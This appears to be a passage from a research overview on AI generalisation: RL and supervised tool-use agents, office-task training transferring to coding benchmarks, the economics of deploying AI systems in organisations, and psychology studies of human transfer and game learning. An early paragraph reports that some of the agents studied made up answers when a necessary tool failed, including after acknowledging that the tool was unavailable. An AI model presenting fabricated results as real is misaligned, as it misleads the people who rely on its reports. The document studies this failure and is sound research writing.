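The RL agent kept 96% of its accuracy in the medical domain, and the supervised agent kept 72%. But each medical tool had a counterpart among the original ones, so a chain of steps that worked for places also worked for clinics. Reversing the order of the tools changed the structure of the task. For example, an agent that had learned to find a place's name from its telephone number now had to find the number from the name. The instructions stated the new order, but both agents often followed the old one, and both kept only about 48% of their accuracy. The supervised agent's figure is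 unstable, since that agent had kept 19% at a checkpoint 200 training steps earlier.

The RL agent also did worse than the supervised one on chatty requests that buried the question in irrelevant detail. A simple remedy may be to add small amounts of irrelevant content to agents' inputs during RL, which *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found consistently made them more robust in other domains. It also found that agents transferred better when trained in environments that gave them richer information and required more complex planning.

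Neither of Lv and colleagues' agents reliably refused impossible tasks. When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, the supervised agent typically ignored the error and made up an answer. The RL agent often noted that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Every training problem had a solution, so the RL agent had never earned a reward for refusing. The original model had refused in 12.2% of these cases, and supervised training reduced this to 0.2%. When the researchers disturbed 30% of the supervised examples, including some with fatal errors that called for a refusal, the rate rose to 99.6%. The failure was therefore easy to fix, at least for developers who had anticipated it.

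### From office work to software

Mehta and colleagues trained a much larger model, with 122 billion parameters, on tasks closer to those that companies buy. The 363 tasks involved spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and other tools, and none were in software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 tool calls.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
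| Toolathlon (many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The result on SWE-Bench Pro is the most interesting because the model had not trained on tasks of that kind. After training, it solved about 42 more of the 731 problems. It included a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. The researchers saw similar changes in office tasks. In one, the original model calculated sales conversion rates above 100% because it had divided the wrong way round, while the trained model worked out the order of events first. Habits such as checking one's work are useful in both settings, so they could plausibly explain the transfer.

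The experiment can't show how much of this came from RL, because the model first trained on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and could have imitated its behavior. The other gains are also weaker evidence that training on some tasks improves others, since the training tasks shared some tools with Toolathlon and included work in a terminal. The researchers trained the model only once, and their employer, Surge AI, sells environments. At the prices Barber and Denain found, though, 363 tasks would cost $73,000 to $726,000, which is cheap for an improvement across several kinds of work.

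### What does the demand for environments show?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel both took the need for a separate training environment for each skill as a sign that models generalise weakly. Sutskever made the point in an interview in November 2025, and Patel made it a month later in his essay *What are we scaling?* On this view, a model that learned well from experience would not need hundreds of graded exercises in a copy of Excel before people could trust it to use a spreadsheet.

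Mechanize and others expect that training on enough varied environments will produce general skill, as training on enough varied text did for GPT-3. If they are right, companies buy so many environments today because their models have not yet trained on enough of them. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this view.

Demand for environments can't settle the dispute alone, because companies would buy them under either view. They need environments for each skill if transfer is poor, and a wide variety of them if transfer depends on variety. Even if transfer is good, direct practice may be worth the money if it makes a product noticeably more reliable, since a few million dollars for 1,000 tasks is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computation. Buyers also seem to count on some transfer between related skills. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble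 each other and draw on common skills.

A more informative test would measure how many tasks a model must train on in an unfamiliar domain to reach a given standard. If that number falls steadily as the model trains in more domains, Mechanize's view gains support, but if it hardly changes, Sutskever and Patel are probably right. Physical Intelligence ran a similar test when it varied the number of homes in its robots' training data, but none of the language model experiments described here tracks how that number changes as domains are added. Cheng and colleagues came closest, but they only compared training on single domains with training on one mixture of six.

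The results from 2026 fit neither view in its extreme form. Training on office tasks made a model better at repairing software, so models can improve at some skills without training environments for them. But the gains on outside tests were 3 to 10 points, compared with 17.5 on tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, and Lv and colleagues' agents lost half their accuracy when familiar tools came in a new order. Those agents were small models trained in a single environment, and Mechanize would also expect poor transfer in that case.

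Public experiments are also far smaller than those the leading companies can afford. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, more than a thousand times as many as Mehta and colleagues used. The companies could learn a lot about transfer at that scale by leaving one kind of work out of training and then testing on it, but they have little reason to publish the results.

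## How much engineering does it take to fit an AI system to a new organisation?

A model can have every skill a job requires and still be useless when a company first installs it, because it has no access to the company's records, cannot enter data into the company's software, and has not been checked on the company's own cases. AI developers pay for training environments before they release a model, and their customers then pay to install it.

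Suppose a farm cooperative asks the crop-disease company for an assistant that growers can send photographs and questions to. It will name the likely disease, look up what the grower has already sprayed on that field, and draft advice for an agronomist to approve. The engineering work to redeploy the system has five parts.

| Part | What somebody has to do at the cooperative |
|---|---|
| Data | Collect the growers' photographs and past advice, and get an agronomist to label them |
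| Connections | Link the assistant to the spraying records, the email system and the list of permitted chemicals |
| Model and harness | Write the instructions, choose the tools, and perhaps fine-tune the model |
| Testing | Run the assistant on past cases and have agronomists mark its answers |
| Monitoring and upkeep | Look for errors, repair connections when other software changes, and retest after each update of the model |

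The earlier experiments on leaves, X-rays and robots mostly measured how much data and further training the systems needed. Such papers barely cover connecting a system to an organisation's other systems and maintaining it, although this work can take up much of a company's budget.

### Costs that arrive after the launch

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) argue that a machine learning system is fairly quick and cheap to build and launch, but difficult and expensive to maintain. They described this problem long before companies had language models to install. Technical debt, a term Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, is the extra work that software engineers face later because they moved quickly. For example, a team that skips tests finishes sooner, but every later change takes longer.

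Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature machine learning system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of a general-purpose package. These figures are an illustration from experience, not a measurement. Because glue code is written around the quirks of one package, even trying out a better package can take too much work.

In ordinary software, engineers can usually change one part without touching the rest, as long as that part still meets its specification. A learned model has no such specification, and it mixes all its inputs, so changing one can alter how much the others count. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a company adopts new product numbers but keeps both the old and new numbers in its model to ease the transition. A year later,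 somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on the products where it still relied on them. Waymo's school-bus fault was similar, since an update to one component disrupted another that depended on it.

Adaptations that take little work can also make later changes harder. Suppose the crop-disease company keeps its first farm's model and trains a small second model to correct its answers for the second farm, then a third to correct the second model's answers for another farm. Each correction takes little data. But if the company improves the first model, its errors change, and the other two models keep correcting errors that no longer occur. The company may then be unable to improve one part without making the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend teaching a single model to distinguish the cases, or accepting the extra work of separate models.

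Problems in the data can stay hidden for years. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, who worked on applications such as cancer diagnosis, crop disease and wildlife protection. A "data cascade" is their term for a problem in the data whose harmful effects build up later in a project. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two to three years to appear.

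Many of these cascades were distribution shifts. A system for detecting traffic violations failed when bad weather slightly moved the roadside cameras. A clean-energy team trained a model on satellite data from the north-eastern United States, but could not use it in the intended region because the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. A team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but the patrollers disputed the locations. Most poaching attacks were missing from the data, which a held-out test drawn from the same data could not have revealed.

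The 92% is the share of practitioners who reported a cascade from their own experience, not the share of projects that failed. A cascade could mean anything from wasted effort to an abandoned project. Many of the practitioners worked where few digital records existed, and 74% had to collect data from scratch. An insurance company with decades of orderly files would probably have less trouble, though its files could still leave out something its staff know.

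### How long does a system take to pay for itself?

If a company ignores interest, the payback time is

setup cost / (yearly saving − yearly upkeep)

The table applies this to five imaginary systems.

| Setup | Yearly upkeep | Yearly saving | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 6 years |
| $60,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 1.2 years |
| $60,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 | 6 years |
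| $300,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 | 12 years |
| $300,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 2 years |

Cutting the setup cost from $300,000 to $60,000 makes an unattractive project clearly worthwhile, but higher upkeep can cancel the whole benefit. In the fourth row, employees spend a quarter of the time they save on checking the system's work, which doubles the first system's payback time. The last row shows a larger company with twice as much work to automate, which can afford a system that a smaller company should turn down, even if the system works equally well in both.

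Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, did this calculation more carefully for computer vision across American businesses. They identified 414 tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for damage, and asked people familiar with the work how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of a system with that accuracy, including data, computation, engineering and yearly retraining. In their model, a company automates a task if the system costs less over five years than the workers' time.

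Their example is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that could spot spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year. The researchers took their engineering costs from a case study of one industrial project, which cost $1,765,000 to build over six months and $242,840 a year to maintain. At their 5% discount rate, the total is about $2.9 million over five years, before any spending on data or computation. A bakery would need about 220 bakers to recover that cost from salary savings alone.

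They concluded that only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks would be attractive to automate at the costs of the time. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised this share to 33% at most, even when they cut engineering costs by four fifths. It rose to 49% in a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computation and a small engineering team, where a system costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year afterwards. Even at those costs, a bakery would need about 55 bakers for automation to pay for itself.

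The bare-bones case resembles buying a model that already handles the new domain and needs no local photographs or further training. In this calculation, about half of the work would still not be worth automating, because most companies do too little of any one task for the savings to cover even a small team of engineers.

A supplier can spread the cost over many customers. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, estimates that automation would be cheaper than human workers for tasks that account for as much as 88% of vision-task pay if suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices. This assumes that one system can serve every company in an industry. If every bakery needs its own adjustments, much as a hospital group has to tune a sepsis alarm on its own patients, the supplier has to pay for them each time.

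These percentages depend heavily on the cost estimates. The engineering figures come from a single project, which predicted time series and did not involve images. The formula for data costs may also be out of date. It assumes that a model's error falls with the 0.12th power of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes about 320 times as much data. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that they had to extrapolate to high accuracies, though other published curves gave similar results. They also assumed a network the size of VGG-19, which dates from 2014. A baker can now show a general model a photograph of flour and ask whether it looks spoiled, although somebody would still have to test how often the answer is right.

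The model also covers only systems that replace a worker on the whole task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model companies that can choose how accurate a system to buy and leave the remaining work to people. Because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, the cheapest choice is often a mediocre system with a person doing the rest. They found that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks would be attractive for individual companies to automate, mostly in this partial way. The two studies calculate this share differently, so the result does not mean that automation became less attractive after 2024.

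### Engineers inside the client's offices

In 2026 the AI companies began to sell this engineering themselves. OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company in May, with more than $4 billion of initial investment, in partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (companies that connect a client's software). It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The new company's "forward deployed engineers" work inside client organisations alongside managers and staff.

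According to OpenAI (2026), a typical project starts with a study of where AI would be most valuable to the client. The client's managers and the engineers choose a few workflows, such as handling a certain type of customer request. The engineers then design, build and test a system for each workflow and connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools, controls and business processes. These steps cover most of the five parts in the cooperative's table. The announcement also mentions redesigning the work itself, which training the model cannot do.

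Anthropic announced a similar venture a week earlier with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. It is meant for mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build and run AI systems (SVDaily, 2026, *Anthropic Teams Up With Blackstone, Goldman Sachs for AI Company*). The venture launched in July as Ode, a $1.5 billion firm (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*). In October Anthropic was reportedly also planning a European consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*).

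The press release for Anthropic's venture gives an unusual reason for needing engineers over the long term: Claude's capabilities change every month or even every week, so the systems that clients build around it have to change too (Business Wire's *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, and Goldman Sachs*). The release presents this as an opportunity for clients to benefit from better models, but it is also an upkeep cost, caused in part by Anthropic's own updates.

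Engineers are scarce. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners back more than 2,000 businesses. If each business needed three engineers for six months, a staff of 150 would complete 100 projects a year and take 20 years to reach them all. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that AI companies and their private-equity partners are still working out how to hire enough engineers and what to charge. Charging for results would at least give the supplier a reason to keep each installation's cost down.

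### What the working systems look like

The announcements describe what the suppliers hope to do, while *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on the experience of people who had already installed agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in regular use or in a pilot. The interviews and survey took place between April and November 2025.

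Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model exactly as the supplier sold it and adapted it through written instructions and the surrounding software. Five fine-tuned models on example answers, at least for some clients, and only one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. The teams said that further training takes a lot of work, and that they have to repeat it when the supplier releases a new version. Instructions are easier to carry over, but a new version could still break a working agent, so one team kept old models running alongside the new ones. For most teams, the model stayed the same for every client, and the work of redeployment moved into the harness and the tests.

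The teams also limited what their agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 gave them a fixed sequence of steps. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another team's agent investigates software failures and writes reports but cannot change the software. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Such limits make errors less harmful but also reduce how much work the agent can take over.

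Testing took a lot of work because few teams could use an existing test. Building one in a regulated field could take months of collecting and labelling data. One company that makes voice agents found a standard test impractical because every client had its own tools and local ways of speaking. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared two versions. Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, but a mistake by an AI insurance agent may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is late or the company loses money.

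Pan and colleagues found three recurring reliability problems in systems that companies had already installed. Seven teams lacked adequate tests and depended on expert review, five had agents that made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, and five had trouble fitting an agent into old software with existing security and compliance rules. These problems came from both the models and the organisations, and some teams had more than one.

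The study is weak evidence of how often agents fail, because the researchers looked for systems that people were already using. Many survey respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and some questions had only 30 to 60 answers. The agents used 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models may need fewer restrictions. Still, many of these teams thought the effort worthwhile. Of the practitioners who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the same work, 83% preferred the agent.

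### Does the spending show that models are brittle?

The billions of dollars spent on installation work are a poor measure of how badly models adapt, because total spending can rise while adaptation gets easier. If ten companies pay $300,000 each, they spend $3 million. If the price falls to $60,000 and 100 companies buy, they spend $6 million, although each installation costs 80% less.

The cost of a single installation is a better measure, but part of that cost would remain even if the model adapted perfectly. One way to identify that part is to ask what the cooperative would have to do for a capable new agronomist.

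| Work at the cooperative | Would a new agronomist need it? |
|---|---|
| Permission to see the spraying records | Yes |
| A decision on who is liable for bad advice | Yes |
| A link to an old records program | Usually not, because a person can use the program's screens |
| Written versions of rules that only the staff know | Partly, though a person can ask colleagues and remember the answers |
| Hundreds of labelled test cases | No, though a manager would check some of the early work |
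| New tests after each update of the model | No, unless the agronomist is replaced |

The first two rows are unrelated to brittleness. The third depends on whether the model can operate ordinary software, and even a model that can may be slower or less reliable than a direct link. The last three rows reflect the model's weaknesses more. A manager who sees an agronomist handle 20 varied cases well can usually trust her with the next one. Trusting a model on the same evidence is riskier, because it may be relying on a shortcut feature.

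Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on the organisations. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. The last stage can go only as fast as people, companies and institutions change their habits and rules. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around them. On this view, the cooperative could get a much better model next year and still need the same permissions and the same decision about liability.

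Much of the evidence fits their account. OpenAI's engineers redesign their clients' workflows, and a quarter of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed struggled with old software and existing rules. Companies needed engineers to fit software to their businesses long before that software used machine learning. Brookings also points out that high fixed costs favour large companies in other areas of computing. Between 2009 and 2018, 250 firms accounted for 85% of American private spending on software developed in-house.

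Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view in *What are we scaling?*. He thinks people cite slow adoption to excuse abilities that the models lack. If models really worked like human employees, he argues, companies would take them on faster than they hire people. A model could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and its copies could share what they learned about the job. Hiring a person is also risky, whereas a company could make as many copies as it liked of a model that had already done the job well.

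Patel's example is a good objection to blaming institutions for everything. Companies regularly give outside contractors access to their systems, so they know how to handle permissions and liability. But the example assumes that the company lets a model read all its files, which a security department may refuse, and that the files contain what the model needs. The Indian patrollers knew about poaching attacks that no one had recorded, so even a capable human newcomer would have had to ask them.

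In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised a different objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. They pointed out that people in cautious professions, such as medicine, had taken up chatbots quickly without waiting for their institutions to adapt. But a doctor who consults a chatbot does most of the integration work herself. She decides what the model needs to know, types it in, judges the answer and enters the result in the hospital's records. The work of connecting and checking the system only becomes apparent when the hospital wants it to run without her.

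Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that better models alone will not remove the redeployment cost, and the bare-bones calculation supports them. But slow adoption does not show that organisations are the main obstacle, because fixed workflows, step limits and constant human checking are also what one would expect if models were unreliable in unfamiliar cases. Both sides could learn more from the hours engineers spend at successive clients in the same industry. If the tenth insurance company takes nearly as long as the first, either the models or the insurers' systems differ too much for the earlier work to carry over, and a breakdown of those hours would show which. OpenAI says it wants to reuse its best solutions across clients, but its announcement gives no figures for the work involved.

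## How well do people carry what they know into new tasks?

Comparing an AI system with a capable new agronomist assumes that people adapt easily to new work. Psychologists have tested this assumption for more than a century, and people have done surprisingly badly on many of the tests.

Near transfer takes place between very similar tasks, such as using a Samsung phone and then an iPhone, and far transfer between loosely related ones, such as Latin and mathematics. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) splits the distance between tasks into nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers: the type of skill, the change in performance that counts as success, and how much people must remember without help. The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the people involved, and the medium, such as speech or writing.

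For example, a student who learns about averages in class may need them a year later to judge whether a fungicide worked. The subject, place, time and purpose have all changed, though the calculation is the same. Barnett and Ceci therefore think it is a mistake to look for a single number that measures how much far transfer people achieve.

### Practising on rectangles

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth asked people to estimate the areas of paper shapes, with three squares of known size drawn on a card for comparison. The subjects then practised on rectangles, often making more than a thousand guesses and checking the true area after each one. Finally, they repeated the first test. The table shows how much each subject's average error changed.

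| Subject | Rectangles like those in practice | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | −33% | −30% |
| Be. | −71% | −81% |
| Br. | −39% | −17% |
| J. W. | +11% | +75% |
| W. | −74% | +18% |
| E. B. | −58% | −25% |

The median error fell by about half on rectangles but only by about a fifth on triangles, circles and other shapes, where two subjects got worse. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably helps with a second task only where the two tasks share identical elements, which can be habits as well as facts. Only one subject, identified as Be., improved more on the other shapes than on rectangles. Be. had learned to correct for a constant error in one direction, which works for any shape.

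The individual figures are unreliable because the study had six subjects and no untrained group for comparison. Thorndike and Woodworth also acknowledged that they had measured only how well people did on the second task, and that practice on the first might still have helped people improve faster at the second.

### A fortress and a tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether people would use the solution to one problem to solve another that looked quite different. In one of the problems, a doctor has a ray that can destroy a stomach tumour. At full strength it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and at low strength it would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

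Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. When students could reread this story and knew that it might help, 76% found at least part of the solution to the tumour problem, compared with 8% of those who had read no story. In another version, the general divides his army only to put on an impressive parade. That story matched the tumour problem less closely, and 49% of its readers found the solution.

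Far fewer students solved the problem when they had to notice the connection themselves. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, and 11 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, three found at least part of the solution, and perhaps only one had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well. The students without a hint had the knowledge and could apply it, but most didn't realise it was relevant.

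The effect of a hint varies in size. When students memorised only the fortress story, 43% solved the problem before the hint and 76% after it. Across Gick and Holyoak's experiments of 1980 and 1983, about 10% of people solved the problem without a story, about 30% with one, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

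People use earlier examples more readily when the subject stays the same. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) cite studies in which beginners in statistics, programming and word processing often used worked examples as guides. Already being stuck on a problem may also help. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people with an unsolved puzzle used a later clue without prompting. Gick and Holyoak had earlier found no benefit from a similar order, in which students worked on the tumour problem before reading the story.

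Most of these experiments used short puzzles with one clever solution, so they are weaker evidence about work that takes many steps. They still suggest caution in comparing people with language models that have examples in their prompts. Whoever chose the examples has already decided that they are relevant, which in effect gives the model the hint.

### What a chess master remembers

Chess masters can glance at a board and then rebuild most of it from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether this reflects a better memory in general. They showed positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On random arrangements, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner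 had on real positions.

Chase and Simon's explanation is that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, as single items. Real games are in effect their training distribution, and random boards contain few of the patterns they have learned.

Three players are a small sample, and later studies found that experts keep some of their advantage. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reviewed 45 studies of chess players, musicians, programmers and other experts. Experts remembered random material better than less skilled people in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. A few familiar groups of pieces turn up even on random boards, and experts know more of them.

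### Can chess or music lessons make children smarter?

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. Playing chess might improve cognitive ability, or people who already score higher might be more likely to take up the game and do well at it.

Only experiments can separate these explanations. *Does Far Transfer Exist* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of many experiments on children. The comparison group either carried on as usual (a passive control) or took up a different new activity (an active control), which accounts for the effects of excitement and high expectations. The table shows the trained children's advantage in standard deviations.

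| Training and outcome | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, on other abilities and school subjects | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Memory training, on other abilities and school subjects | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Memory training, on similar memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

An effect of 0.25 standard deviations would be almost 4 IQ points, and 0.03 would be less than half a point. Near transfer from memory training persisted in comparisons with active controls, but far transfer nearly disappeared. Chess lessons had an average effect of 0.34, but the only one of those studies with an active control found an effect of 0.10.

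Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined reviews of memory training, music, chess and video games. The average far-transfer effect was zero after they allowed for placebo effects and unpublished results. They point out that a typical study had about 20 people per group, while reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175. When a study that small finds a significant effect, its estimate of the effect is probably too large.

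The evidence on music is still disputed. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed data that Sala and Gobet had published in 2020. In some of those studies, the control group practised the sounds of speech and was then tested on that same skill, so the test measured near transfer for the control group but far transfer for the music pupils. After Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, music had an effect of 0.23, which is small even if they were right to remove them. Their objection is reasonable, but they chose which comparisons to remove after the results were known, and dropping the strongest control groups would tend to favour music.

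Detterman (1993) went much further and argued that people do not regularly transfer what they learn. The training studies don't support such a broad claim, because they mostly tested whether practice at one activity improves general mental abilities. Reading and arithmetic are useful in almost any job, even if learning them doesn't improve a person's memory.

### Learning the next task faster

In *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz (1999) argue that most of these tests miss the main benefit of earlier learning. The usual test gives people a new problem and no chance to look anything up, ask for help, or try again after feedback. Bransford and Schwartz would instead test "preparation for future learning" by giving people something new to learn and measuring how well they learn it.

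One simple measure is the share of effort saved:

saving = 1 − (effort to learn the new task with earlier training / effort without it)

Suppose an agronomist who knows tomatoes needs 10 days to learn to diagnose peppers, and a beginner needs 40. Knowing tomatoes reduces the learning time by 1 − 10/40 = 75%. But if both made the same number of mistakes on their first morning, a test that morning would have found no transfer. Some of the peach-leaf networks likewise did badly when first used in the orchard but recovered after a little fine-tuning.

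In one of Bransford and Schwartz's examples, fifth-grade pupils and college students had to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group produced a good plan, so a standard test would suggest that years of education had made no difference. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would need to find out, the younger pupils mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat. The college students were more likely to ask about ecosystems and habitats, which would have helped them much more to research the problem. They were also older, so schooling may not explain all of the difference.

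*Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning* (Schwartz and Martin, 2004) reports a more controlled test. Some ninth-grade students tried to invent their own way to solve a statistics problem, while others learned a method from the teacher and practised it. Both groups did equally well on a later transfer problem. But when the test also contained a worked example to learn from, the students who had tried to invent a method did better. The usual test, which has no such example, would have missed this advantage. Experiments of this kind are far rarer than studies of memory training, so it is hard to say how large such benefits usually are.

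### A game with nothing familiar in it

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on prior knowledge when they learn a new game. Their game had ladders to climb, a key to collect and enemies to avoid, and new players could guess most of this from the pictures. The researchers then made versions that hid these clues, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks of colour or making it hard to tell objects from the background.

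People finished the original game in about two minutes. When the game was changed so that much of their prior knowledge was useless, they took more than 20 minutes. The most important knowledge was very general, such as the expectation that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike. Some of the delay may have occurred because the changed screen was confusing to read, but the experiment suggests that much of people's speed in a new game comes from what they learned before they started.

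These players used their knowledge without a hint, unlike most of Gick and Holyoak's students. People who see a ladder immediately think of climbing, but nothing in a description of a tumour would make them think of a fortress. People seem to transfer knowledge easily when the new situation looks familiar, but often fail when it is similar only in structure.

### Help from other people

At work, people can usually get help with the step that Gick and Holyoak's students found hardest. A colleague who says "this is like the mildew we had last spring" gives the new agronomist both the relevant case and the hint to use it. She can also ask what to look for, watch someone else make a diagnosis, and have her early diagnoses corrected.

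Instruction has much larger effects than brain training, but it teaches the skill being tested. VanLehn (2011) reviewed experiments in *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring* and found that students with a human tutor did 0.79 standard deviations better than students without one. Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that comparing examples can also help. People were more likely to solve the tumour problem without a hint if they had first compared two stories with the same solution. But even after comparing several examples, often no more than half of the people in such experiments transfer the solution without a hint.

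### Which claims have good evidence?

Research suggests that people often fail to apply old knowledge unless prompted, but usually learn a new job from fairly little experience. Many believe that people also notice when they lack the knowledge or skill a task requires.

The best-supported finding is that people often fail to apply what they know to new problems, at least when those problems look different on the surface. Researchers have repeated the basic experiment for decades, and a hint to use the earlier knowledge helps, which shows that people often don't notice the connection on their own. There is also strong evidence that brain training has little or no effect on general abilities.

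The claim that people can learn a new job with little experience is well supported for simple tasks such as Dubey's game, but for whole jobs it rests mainly on everyday observation. It also depends on which experience one counts. An agronomist may become useful within a few weeks of being hired, but she arrives with years of schooling and a lifetime of looking at plants, reading and talking to people. A fair comparison has to count this earlier learning as well as the machine's pretraining.

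The common belief that people recognise their own limits is partly true. Hart (1965) found that when people could not recall an answer, their sense of whether they knew it helped predict whether they would recognise it later. But in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic estimated that they had done better than 62% of others, when they had done better than about 12%. Critics attribute part of this gap to a statistical effect, since people with very low scores have little room to underestimate themselves. Even so, the result gives no reason to assume that beginners will know when to stop and ask. Medicine requires new doctors to pass examinations and work under supervision before they can practise alone, rather than relying on them to recognise their own limits.

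## How do people and machines compare when both face the same new task?

Ten years ago, video games were a standard example of something people learned far faster than machines. In 2026 several groups gave people and AI systems the same unfamiliar games. In some of these tests the best systems needed no more practice than people did, although they had far more preparation beforehand.

### Minutes against hundreds of hours

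In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues used the Atari game Frostbite to show how differently people and machines learned. The player builds an igloo by jumping on drifting ice floes and has to get inside before freezing. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned such games by reinforcement learning from the screen's pixels and the score. It trained for about 924 hours on each game, while the professional player it was compared with practiced for about two. The network still scored less than a tenth of the professional's score on Frostbite. Later versions beat the professional but also needed hundreds of hours, while a beginner can grasp the basics in minutes.

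Lake and his colleagues also pointed out that people can immediately switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score. A network that had learned to maximise the score would need retraining.

The comparison was uneven because the network started from random weights, while the people had years of experience with objects, animals and other games. Lake and his colleagues argued that machines should also start with some basic knowledge, such as an understanding of physical objects and of other agents' goals. Language models have since acquired a lot of starting knowledge by training on text.

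### How many steps to the first win?

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with eight reasoning models, a newer kind of language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. The human data came from recordings of 32 adults who each learned six simple games in a brain scanner. The researchers gave the same games to the models, which came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

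Each game took place on a grid of coloured squares, and the colours gave no clue to the rules. In one game, Bait, the player has to collect a key and reach a door, and can cross deadly holes only after pushing boxes into them. New players don't know any of this, or even which square they control. Later levels add new objects and rules, so players have something to discover throughout.

The main measure was the number of steps a learner took to first win a level, including steps in failed attempts. The table shows the medians for three of the games, the average of the medians across all games, and the share of levels each learner won.

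| Learner | Bait | Chase | Zelda | All games | Levels won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 124 | 62 | 73 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44 | 68 | 49 | 71 | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70 | 82 | 52 | 78 | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 46 | No wins | 61 | 11% |
| EMPA | 127 | 455 | 197 | 312 | 64% |
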